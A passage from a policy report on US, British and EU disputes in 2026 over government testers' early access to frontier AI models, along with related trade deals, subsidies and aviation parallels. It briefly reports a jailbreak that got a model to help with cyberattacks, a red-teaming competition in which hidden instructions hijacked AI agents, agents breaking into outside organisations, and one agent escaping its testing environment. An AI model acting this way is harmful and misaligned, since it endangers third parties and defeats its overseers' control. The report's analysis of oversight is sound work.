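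Neither reason involves industrial rivalry, and Britain's early access fits rivalry as badly as its earlier joint tests with the United States did.

European pressure grew through May. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments use daily. Thirty members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission, and a parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a hearing, but the company declined because of the short notice. Meanwhile, competition between companies was widening access. OpenAI was offering the Commission a new model that could find and exploit software flaws, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

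Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026), citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reports that Anthropic told the Commission over the following weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. The talks then turned to "secure access" on the European side, according to a source cited in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. At the start of June, ENISA had therefore been offered access but did not have the model.

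The US government had been arranging early access to models for itself. In early May, it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, alongside updated agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

### The June directive

On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5 for customers worldwide and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of approved organisations. In the weeks before, AISI, the US government and several private testers had tried to break Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that would unlock a wide range of the model's hacking skills.

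Three days later, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national. GovConWire reports that the company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak for Fable. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, a timeline of the dispute, traces the directive to researchers at Amazon who had used the model to learn how to conduct a cyberattack. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said this turned up a few minor, known flaws that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also find without a jailbreak. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and the government had given it only verbal evidence, so outsiders have little basis for judging how serious the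 jailbreak was.

The sequence of events still supports a security motive. Commerce imposed controls on only the two Anthropic models that were best at hacking, and lifted them after the company added safeguards against the technique that Amazon's researchers had found. Officials were cautious about OpenAI too. In the same month, the administration asked it to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI offered the model first to customers the government had approved.

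A ban by nationality is a clumsy defence against a jailbreak, since an American criminal can type the same prompt as a foreign one. The Commerce Department most likely restricted access this way because it was using export controls, which depend on who receives a technology.

Officials described the outcome partly in terms of national advantage. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes Benno Kass, a Commerce spokesman, as saying the department had worked to "ensure America remains the global leader in AI while safeguarding our security". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in a post that his office had approved Fable 5 partly to "strengthen America's leadership in AI" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). The president's executive order of 2 June had already paired AI leadership with security,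 so these phrases are weak evidence about this decision in particular.

The ban also hurt American industry, which a protectionist measure would be meant to help. It took a product away from an American company's customers around the world, weeks after the company filed for a stock-market listing. American customers lost access too, so the shutdown did not give American businesses the advantage they could in principle gain if only their allied competitors were denied the best models.

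Hostility to Anthropic may have played a part. The Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after Anthropic insisted on limits to the military use of its models. In June, Anthropic received a legal order, while OpenAI received a request. The two cases are not quite comparable, because Fable was already on sale and GPT-5.6 was not. OpenAI had also been discussing its release with the administration since before the directive, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

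On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", and on 30 June Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic made four commitments to its US government partners, including more pre-release access and fast notice of significant jailbreaks, so Washington would learn more about future models. AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards, but the ban had also covered its staff for 18 days, while those safeguards were in dispute.

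After the controls ended, Fable 5 returned to the general public, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still had no access to Mythos 5 at that point.

### Trusted partners at the G7

While the ban was in force, the leaders of the G7 countries met at Évian-les-Bains in France. The Commission had already warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Around the opening dinner, delegates talked to American officials, mainly Lutnick, about exempting a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) attributes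 this account to three unnamed diplomats, one of whom said that the partners could be countries or companies.

That choice matters a good deal for safety testing. A scheme for companies would give a bank in Frankfurt a tool for finding flaws in its own systems, while one for countries could also cover the institutes that examine whether the model is safe. European leaders tended to ask for both at once. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said it was in the common interest of Europe and the United States for people and businesses to use the best models with confidence, as reported in B.T.'s *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens* (2026). An American official could reasonably interpret that as a customer's request for access.

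On 17 June the G7 leaders promised in a joint statement to cooperate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. The G7 has no formal powers, and the promise did not amount to an exemption. A scheme limited to G7 members would, for reasons of diplomatic history, have included Japan and excluded South Korea, although both are allies that compete with American industry.

The phrase "trusted partners" appeared again in Lutnick's letter of 26 June, but Anthropic described the recipients as "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers".

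European governments were still asking for access when NATO leaders prepared to meet in Ankara in July. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency and other American agencies were by then testing Mythos for digital espionage as well as for defence. Espionage is a better reason for secrecy than the jailbreak was, because a government that plans to spy with a model may not want even its allies to measure what the model can do.

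### Two launches in September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra two days later. The UK's AISI tested Astra before its release, according to a Cabinet Office spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The Financial Times reported that AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before launch, but that Anthropic had given access to comparable American organisations.

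On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had access to Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra, and that OpenAI had earlier supplied GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*). According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, ENISA had Astra within about a week of its launch but waited five months for Mythos after Anthropic's announcement in April. It did not get Mythos 5.1.

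About 100 days passed between Anthropic's offer to ENISA and the confirmation that testing had begun. The June ban accounts for 18 of those days. Techzine reports months of wrangling over the nature and scope of access, which Anthropic limited to defensive use. The European side also had to arrange a secure way to use the model, and the American limits on Mythos 5 after June may have added to the delay.

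The two September launches are the closest thing to a controlled comparison in 2026. AISI and the US administration were the same in both cases and the dates were close, but the company and the model differed. A general American policy of denying allies access to models should have stopped AISI from testing Astra. A policy of withholding any model with dangerous cyber skills should have stopped it too, since OpenAI warned about Astra's at launch.

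The explanation is therefore probably specific to Anthropic or to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had just been through a ban and may have been wary of showing a new model to foreigners without clear permission. Mythos 5.1 also had relaxed safeguards and went only to approved Glasswing partners. By August those partners needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, according to two unnamed sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, although the White House calls participation voluntary. The US government, rather than Anthropic, may therefore have decided who got access.

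British officials' fear of protectionism, which the Financial Times reported, shows how the decision looked from London and little about why Anthropic made it.

In April, AISI's skill at testing could explain why it got access before anyone in the EU. In September, neither of the two European bodies, AISI and ENISA, had Mythos 5.1, although AISI was as skilled as before. Whoever decided on access separated Americans from foreigners and did not favour the closer ally or the better testers.

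### The White House request

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that the report relied on unnamed sources. A senior US official, also unnamed, explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

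That remark is the most direct evidence of protectionism in the sequence, because it concerns who owns the models rather than what they can do. It could also mean only that the US government expects to inspect American companies' products before foreigners do. *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the American position as a claim to go first. Foreign testers would still have time to examine a model if the Americans finished well before its launch. That may be how AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in time under a policy that supposedly covered every model.

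It is hard to see why showing a model to British government testers a few days before its launch would be dangerous, which counts against a pure security motive. Politico's sources said American officials wanted to finish their review before companies shared the models with international partners. A review meant to find out whether a model is safe might sensibly come before any outside access, but this condition again treats foreigners differently from Americans.

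Trump has said publicly that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, Kommersant reports. His comments suggest a motive other than commercial rivalry, because an administration that objects to international oversight would turn away even an institute from a country with no AI companies.

Kommersant also dates Anthropic's refusal to share Mythos 5.1 to after the White House request, but the model launched more than three weeks before Politico's report. The White House may have made an earlier request, as the official's remark about every model implies. Otherwise, Anthropic acted first on its own and Kommersant conflated two separate events. It is therefore unclear whether the restriction on Mythos 5.1 came from the government or the company.

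### The reversal in October

According to The Straits Times, The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped its request, so American developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, confirmed the next day that pre-release testing would continue. The Telegraph said he had lobbied for the change. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan credited a recent AI summit hosted by King Charles. He was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

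Seventeen days separated the Telegraph's report from Politico's. A firm belief that British testers were a security risk would usually last longer than that, as would a settled industrial strategy. American officials could also have cited an AISI test in July that led AI agents to act against real people, but their reported reasons do not include it. The quick reversal suggests that the White House held its preference weakly or was bargaining.

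On 13 October, Britain and Canada renewed their AI security partnership, with a stronger focus on sharing information about frontier AI risks and exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The two governments promised each other more cooperation even though both want strong AI industries. But neither offered access to a domestic company's most valuable unreleased product, where industrial and safety interests would conflict most.

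OpenAI continued to cooperate. On 1 December AISI published its tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra without their cyber safeguards. Both models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network. An American company was therefore helping a foreign government test the company's most dangerous models about two months after the White House had tried to put American testers first, which is good evidence that the reversal was real for OpenAI. The report came out after GPT-6.2 Astra launched, and it does not establish whether AISI had access to the model before then.

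Even after the reversal, Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in November that AISI's reliance on early access had been "under threat". They urged AISI to prove its value in ways that do not depend on its relationships with the leading developers.

### Brussels and its legal powers

The EU's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. They let the Commission restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

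The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests to developers about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euronews reported that the requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after the companies' agents had broken into outside organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews story.

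Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents. One of the agents had escaped from a testing environment, so the Act's exclusion for pre-market testing may apply. Virkkunen described only requests for information, and requesting documents is a weaker step than demanding the model itself.

ENISA, by contrast, got access to Mythos through a negotiated arrangement. The Next Web treats this as one of the first examples of the AI Act's system at work, but ENISA is a cybersecurity agency and does not enforce the Act's rules on models. Anthropic completed the arrangement 39 days after the new powers took effect, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure mattered. The threat of compulsion may have helped with Anthropic, but it cannot be the only reason developers cooperate, because OpenAI had been willing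 to offer Brussels a model in May, before the powers existed.

The Commission and ENISA are preparing a European plan for structured access to advanced models, including a secure testing platform that they expect to have ready by the end of 2026. If ENISA gets access to the next model much faster, the lack of a secure place to run the model was probably a major cause of the earlier delay.

### The record, tester by tester

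| Tester | Model and launch | Access | Delay after launch | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos Preview, April | April | About a week at most | AISI and British government |
| AISI | Fable 5, 9 June | In the weeks before launch | None | Anthropic |
| AISI | Mythos 5.1, 1 September | None before launch | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | Before launch | None | British government |
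| AISI | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, 22 September | Reportedly on hold until US tests were complete | Unknown | Unnamed sources |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra, autumn | By 1 December | Unknown | AISI |
| CAISI | Mythos 5.1, 1 September | Probably before launch | Probably none | Inference from unnamed sources |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, 9 June | By 10 September | Three months | European Commission |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | By 10 September | About a week | European Commission |
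| ENISA | Mythos 5.1, 1 September | None by 10 September | Unknown | European Commission |
| AI Office | No model reported | Information requests from 24 August | Not applicable | European Commission and trade press |
| Japanese and South Korean institutes | No model reported | No date reported | Unknown | Not applicable |

The entry for CAISI is an inference, because the Financial Times mentioned comparable American organisations without naming it. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic makes early access likely. The dates also don't show what each tester received. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing, and ENISA would learn less about what an attacker could do from a version with stronger safeguards.

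The most serious gap in the evidence is whether Japan and South Korea had access. Stanciuc writes that only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate Mythos at first, but does not name the others. If only one of them had received a particular model, the difference would be worth studying, since Japan and South Korea are both American allies with strong technology industries.

No event in 2026 comes close to isolating the effect of industrial rivalry. Britain and Germany received different treatment in April, but they also differed in testing skill and in their ties to Anthropic. The June directive treated all foreigners alike, and as far as is known, the decision on Mythos 5.1 did too.

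The refusals also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because they all involved one government and two companies, and the earlier ones may have caused the later ones. If Anthropic kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI because it feared another ban, then the June and September cases are partly one event, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. The case of GPT-6 Astra disproves the claim that Washington had closed its companies' models to allied testers, but the year's events cannot show how often commercial motives decide who gets access.

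In every dispute, foreigners were also asking for access to American models. Nobody yet knows whether Britain, France or South Korea would give American testers early access to a leading model of their own.

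## Subsidies, trade disputes and national AI programmes

On 18 September 2025, during President Trump's state visit, the United States and Britain signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covered AI, nuclear power and quantum computing. American companies announced £31 billion of investment alongside it. The deal included the partnership between the two countries' AI testing institutes, CAISI and AISI, and tied the whole package to a separate trade negotiation.

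### A testing partnership inside a trade deal

Under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain, the two institutes were to work on best practice in measuring AI models, improve their understanding of the most advanced ones, and exchange staff. The text contains nothing about sharing test results, access to models or incident reports. In the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom*, Michael Kratsios, who heads its science office, described the deal as a way to export America's "world-class tech stack", meaning its chips, data centres and models.

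The memorandum's third section allowed it to take effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, which dealt with tariffs and market access. AISI's new programme of work with CAISI therefore depended on progress in trade matters such as beef and steel, over which AISI has no say.

Washington invoked that section in December 2025. It objected to British food rules and to Britain's digital services tax, a 2 per cent levy on large technology companies' revenues that raises about £800 million a year, according to TechRepublic's *US Puts £31B Tech Deal With UK on Hold* (2025). American officials also disliked Britain's online safety rules. News Central's *UK Seeks Talks After US Halts Tech Deal* reports that Kratsios said work would resume once Britain had made substantial progress on its trade commitments. British officials said the Americans had pushed for concessions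 outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025).

None of these complaints concerned AISI or its tests. Washington held back a package that happened to include testing to win concessions on other matters. In the earlier models, by contrast, a government withholds information because the information itself would help a competitor.

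The institutes nevertheless kept working together. The memorandum did not change existing agreements, so the suspension did not affect their 2024 agreement on joint tests and access to models. In March 2026 the minister Baroness Lloyd told the House of Lords that AISI still had an agreement with CAISI, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At about that time the institutes published a paper with the security company Gray Swan and several AI developers on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people to hijack 13 models, each of which was hijacked at least once. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed in July.

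A few days after the suspension, Fattahi (2025), in *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, predicted that it would not end cooperation on AI safety but would remove the structure meant to deepen it. The planned staff exchange is probably the most important part of that structure. An American tester who spends six months in London learns which of AISI's tests are unreliable and whom to call when something goes wrong, and very little of that appears in a joint paper. The governments had also planned a working group of ministers, to meet within six months of the deal taking effect, and a count of publications would not capture the loss of either the group or the exchange.

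Talks on the US-UK tech prosperity deal had resumed by February 2026, beginning with nuclear power and fusion (domain-b, *US-UK tech prosperity deal talks resume with focus on nuclear and fusion*, 2026). In August Britain signalled that it might reconsider its digital services tax after Washington threatened a 100 per cent tariff and said this was "not a bluff" (Ventura, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*, 2026). By late October the revival was still only partial, and the tax and online safety remained unresolved, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026).

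No report links the tax dispute to the White House's request that developers hold new models back from AISI, and the officials who explained the request spoke of American companies and American testers. The tax was still in dispute when Prime Minister Andy Burnham met Trump in New York on 22 September, two days before Politico reported the request. The December suspension shows that Washington was willing to bargain with a package containing AI testing, but not that it did so again in September.

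### The Japanese and Korean deals

The United States signed similar deals with Japan and South Korea in October 2025, without the British condition. The deal with Japan, published by its Cabinet Office as *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025), took effect when both sides signed it. South Korea's took effect on the last signature, according to Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU to Bolster Tech and AI* (2025), though an AI-assisted news page is a weak source for a legal detail. In February 2026, two months after Washington froze the British deal, American and Korean ministers agreed to set up a working group to carry out their own deal, Asia Business Daily (2026) reported.

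The British condition more likely reflects the state of each country's trade negotiation than fear of competitors. South Korea makes advanced chips and Britain mostly does not, so fear of competitors should have led to stricter terms for South Korea. Washington also had other ways to put pressure on Seoul. In a separate memorandum, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in projects that Washington selects. The threat of tariffs enforces that promise, according to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026).

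The Asian deals still mix testing with trade. *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (White House, 2025) lists CAISI's partnerships with both countries' institutes alongside coordinated AI exports. The Korean deal also includes a commitment to reduce burdens on technology companies, particularly barriers to data hosting. The same deal therefore covers Korea's disputed cloud rules and its work with CAISI, although neither formally depends on the other.

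The wording about the institutes differs slightly too. The British text gives them a shared mission to promote "secure AI innovation". The aims in the Japanese text are to promote AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy ecosystem, and to understand models better "to drive continued AI adoption". A test that finds a serious flaw might slow adoption, at least for a while, so an official who took that phrase literally could see the result as a failure of the partnership, though nobody has reported such a case.

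Neither Asian deal protects testing from a later trade dispute. All of these documents are non-binding, and either side can end the Japanese one, by default with 180 days' notice. Washington could threaten to leave the Japanese deal during a dispute over cars, though it would have to make a new threat, whereas the British text already contained one.

### Money for chips and models

The governments spend very different amounts on their industries, and much more on chips than on models.

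| Government | Support for chips | Support for national models |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $39 billion in manufacturing incentives under the 2022 CHIPS Act; a 35 per cent tax credit for new plants; about 10 per cent of Intel | No comparable programme for a national model |
| European Union | A target of €43 billion in public and private investment by 2030 | €20 billion planned for large AI computing centres; €37.4 million for OpenEuroLLM, a family of open models |
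| Japan | More than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 | About ¥1 trillion planned over five years |
| South Korea | A ₩33 trillion package (about $23 billion) | About ₩530 billion for a contest to build national models |
| Britain | Up to £1 billion over ten years from 2023 | A £500 million Sovereign AI Fund |

These are announced totals, and they cover different things. The European chip figure includes private money, much of the Korean package is loans, and Japan's ¥10 trillion covers AI as well as chips. Britain's fund was due to launch in April 2026, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records.

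Subsidies could discourage governments from sharing evaluations. Suppose South Korea's testing institute finds that a model from a state-funded company readily helps with cyberattacks. The Japanese government would want to know, because Japanese companies might buy the model. But Japan is paying for models of its own, and customers could switch to those if the warning leaked. The Korean ministry that chose the company would also have to explain its choice to parliament.

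A government that owns part of a company has an even more direct reason to withhold information about flaws in its products. In August 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of Intel, largely by converting promised grants into shares. If American testers found a flaw in an Intel chip that let one data centre customer read another's model weights, telling allies early would help them protect their systems, but it might lower the value of the government's shares.

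No published account documents a government, including any in the table, withholding an AI evaluation from an ally because it had subsidised or partly owned the company concerned. This is only modest evidence that subsidies are harmless, since an official who did this would have no reason to record it. But the argument that subsidies discourage sharing rests for now on governments' motives, and the known cases do not fit it well.

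France is the best case to examine. Its public investment bank, Bpifrance, has held shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023. So when the French state helped Britain test Mistral Large for hacking ability, it had a small financial interest in Mistral.

South Korea's programme also complicates the argument. Its science ministry chose five teams in August 2025 and dropped two of them in January 2026. Reviewers rejected Naver Cloud's entry partly because it used components from a Chinese model. The ministry announced this publicly, although it embarrassed one of the country's best-known technology companies. The finding concerned originality rather than safety, but it shows that a government can make funding conditional on tests and publish an unfavourable result.

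The Korean contestants also released their models' weights, so AISI or CAISI could test them without asking Seoul for access. OpenEuroLLM's models are also meant to be open. Public money makes testing by allies easier in these programmes, because governments want many domestic companies to build on the models they pay for and therefore favour open release. The models that allies struggled to reach in 2026 belonged to Anthropic and OpenAI, which sell to the US government but are not state programmes. A subsidised model that was both closed and competitive with the American leaders would be a stronger test of whether subsidies limit allies' access, but none of the four other governments has one yet.

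### Testers inside ministries that promote industry

Governments can want companies to succeed even when they don't own them. CAISI's current mandate dates from June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it. He complained that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would evaluate and enhance American innovation. He also told it to help secure American dominance in international AI standards and to assess the capabilities of adversaries' AI systems.

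CAISI then renegotiated its earlier agreements with developers to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI plan, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. It also became the government's main contact for companies that want their commercial models tested.

CAISI's publications reflect the mandate fairly closely. NIST tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model released in November 2025, and reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at its release but still behind the leading American ones. In its post on the hijacking competition, CAISI noted that DeepSeek's models had earlier been easier to hijack than leading American ones. It also said that the 13 models in the competition differed sharply, but did not say in the post which had done worst.

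This looks like commercial bias and may be, but CAISI also has an ordinary reason to publish more about Chinese models. Anyone can download many of them, while American companies give CAISI access under voluntary agreements that they can end. Company confidentiality would produce the same pattern even if Lutnick had never mentioned American dominance. The pattern also covers only what CAISI publishes. AISI, a partner in the hijacking paper, may know far more than the public does about how each American model performed.

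CAISI's counterparts have similar conflicts, though their instructions are less explicit. AISI belongs to the department responsible for British AI growth as well as safety. According to the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), the ministerial statement on the institute's change of name in February 2025 opened with a plan to create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. Japan's institute is housed in an agency under the economy ministry, which subsidises chips and models. South Korea's is part of a state research institute under the science ministry, which runs the model contest. The EU's AI Office sits in the Commission department that funds European AI, and some of the office's staff work on promoting it.

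All five have mixed mandates, so that alone cannot explain why some share more than others. AISI publishes detailed tests of American models and gives its software away, although its minister also wants British AI companies to grow. Whether a particular result would hurt a company the ministry cares about probably matters more. AISI rarely faces that problem because Britain has few leading developers of its own. The most obvious exception, Google DeepMind, is based in London but American-owned.

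AISI could soon have a larger commercial stake. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want it to help build a British assurance industry of companies that test and certify other companies' AI. The government thinks the industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Under their proposal, AISI would help set requirements for "sovereign assurance" in critical infrastructure, where only domestic testers would qualify. British firms would also benefit from working closely with the team that maintains Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would require a political decision to widen the institute's remit.

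Their proposal could change what AISI is willing to share. AISI now gives away test methods because it gains when other countries use them. If British companies earned money from a better way to detect deception in models, they might ask AISI not to share the method abroad for a year. But promoting testing companies would give AISI less reason to hide bad results than promoting developers would, because every embarrassing failure would help to sell testing.

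### Two transatlantic forums

Europe and the United States once discussed subsidies and AI risk in the same forum, the Trade and Technology Council, which they created in 2021. Its working groups covered technical standards, supply chains, export controls and other subjects. In December 2022 they agreed to share information about public support for chip-makers, hoping to avoid bidding against each other for the same factory. At the same meeting they endorsed a joint plan for measuring AI risks and developing common terms and standards.

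That meeting took place during a serious dispute over American subsidies. European governments were angry that the Inflation Reduction Act favoured electric cars assembled in North America. The dispute took up much of the ministers' time, but they still agreed on the AI plan. At their last meeting in this format, in April 2024, ministers extended the chip arrangement for three years and promised a dialogue between the EU's AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute.

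The Council lapsed under the second Trump administration. The Network, in which both sides remained members, partly replaced the Council's AI work but does not discuss subsidies. Trade talks moved to tariffs and European digital regulation. The European Parliament approved the resulting trade deal by 440 votes to 151 in June 2026, but the vote did not settle whether the EU's main laws on digital markets and online services would survive American pressure (Stan, 2026, *EU passes Turnberry deal, but the tech fight starts now*).

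The Council's history gives limited support to both sides of the argument. Officials could discuss AI risk during a subsidy dispute, perhaps because a shared vocabulary disadvantaged neither side's industry. But because one forum handled both subjects, a change of government ended the regular meetings on both. An exchange between specialised agencies might have been less visible to ministers and so easier to keep.

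In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to build an AI supply chain among allies, covering critical minerals and chips. France dropped its objections after receiving informal assurances that members would not have to copy American export controls, such as those on chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML. Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior digital official, also wanted a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get even an informal one, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* (Reiners, 2026).

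Viola asked for access as a customer would, and a guarantee for European businesses might not have covered government testers. His failure still matters for testing because it shows the EU could join an American industrial alliance without gaining any claim on the models at its centre. Reiners thinks Washington wants allies to depend on American technology while keeping the right to use that dependence when convenient. He also calls European fears of a deliberate shut-off overblown.

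His evidence suggests that the larger effect may come later. If the June cut-off convinces European governments that access to American models is unreliable, they will have a reason to spend more on their own models and work more closely with other countries in the same position. The EU and Canada were already looking for ways to strengthen their bargaining power. Countries without leading models could end up exchanging safety information better among themselves but less well with the United States.

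### Boeing, Airbus and the 737 MAX

The same allies have a much longer record of subsidies and safety sharing in commercial aircraft. In October 2004 the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about European support for Airbus, and on the same day the EU complained about American support for Boeing. Both won in part. The WTO allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European goods a year, and later allowed the EU to impose them on almost $4 billion of American goods. In June 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

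Safety cooperation grew during the same period. In 2008 the United States and the EU signed an agreement that lets each side's aviation authority rely on much of the other's certification work and provides for exchanging data on accidents and other safety problems. It took effect in May 2011, while appeals in the subsidy cases were still under way. The French, German and Spanish governments all owned shares in Airbus, so the arrangement survived the same conflict of interest that worries people about state-backed AI companies.

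International aviation law helped protect safety warnings from trade disputes. Under the Chicago Convention, the country responsible for an aircraft's design must send essential safety information to the countries where airlines operate it. Aviation authorities also publish orders to fix dangerous faults, because airlines need to see the orders to carry them out. A trade official who wanted to punish Europe could not simply tell the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop warning European airlines about Boeing aircraft. No comparable duty applies to AI test results.

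The 737 MAX crashes of October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people, exposed a different weakness: a regulator cannot pass on information that a manufacturer has concealed from it. New flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down after a faulty sensor reading. Boeing later admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and the FAA-approved training material left it out. European regulators had relied on American certification, so they inherited the gap.

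The competition that did play a part was between companies. Boeing was trying to match a new version of the Airbus A320 and had promised airlines that pilots would need little extra training. Full disclosure of the software threatened that promise. In AI, the equivalent would be a developer giving its home institute an incomplete account of a new model. The institute could then mislead its allies even if it shared everything it had.

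The FAA also kept one damaging result to itself. After the first crash, its staff estimated that without a correction the MAX could suffer more than 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Regulators ordered a warning to pilots but left the aircraft flying. The estimate became public a year later, at a congressional hearing after the second crash. Since the FAA kept it from the American public as well, rivalry with Europe is a poor explanation for the silence. Concern for Boeing, or confidence that the fix would arrive in time, is a better one.

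That episode also suggests that changing an agency's mandate may not be enough to make it independent. The FAA originally had a duty to promote civil aviation as well as to make it safe, until Congress removed the duty to promote it in 1996. Two decades later, the agency still depended too much on Boeing, partly because it let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. Separating CAISI from the promotion of American AI might therefore help less than the center's critics expect if it still relied on the companies for access and information.

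After the second crash, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency grounded the MAX a day before the FAA did. It then insisted on reviewing the design changes itself rather than delegating their approval to the FAA. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, about ten weeks after the FAA, and its director promised that the agency would examine later American designs more closely and independently.

The regulators kept cooperating during the trade dispute. In 2019 the FAA invited nine foreign authorities, including Europe's and Japan's, to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. Their critical report came out on 11 October, a week before the United States imposed its tariffs on European aircraft and other goods.

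Europe could do more of its own testing after losing trust because Boeing needed European approval before European airlines could fly the aircraft. The AI Office has some comparable leverage over models on the EU market. Developers do not need AISI's approval, so if AISI stopped trusting American test results, it would still have to ask the same companies for access to check them.

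## Whether AI incident reports cross borders

AI failures have no counterpart to the Chicago Convention, which covers aviation accidents, and most national duties to report them are very new. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI by July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. If an ally received no incident report in 2026, it may be because no one was required to write one.

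### What developers must report

The table gives the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Confidentiality | Power to share abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
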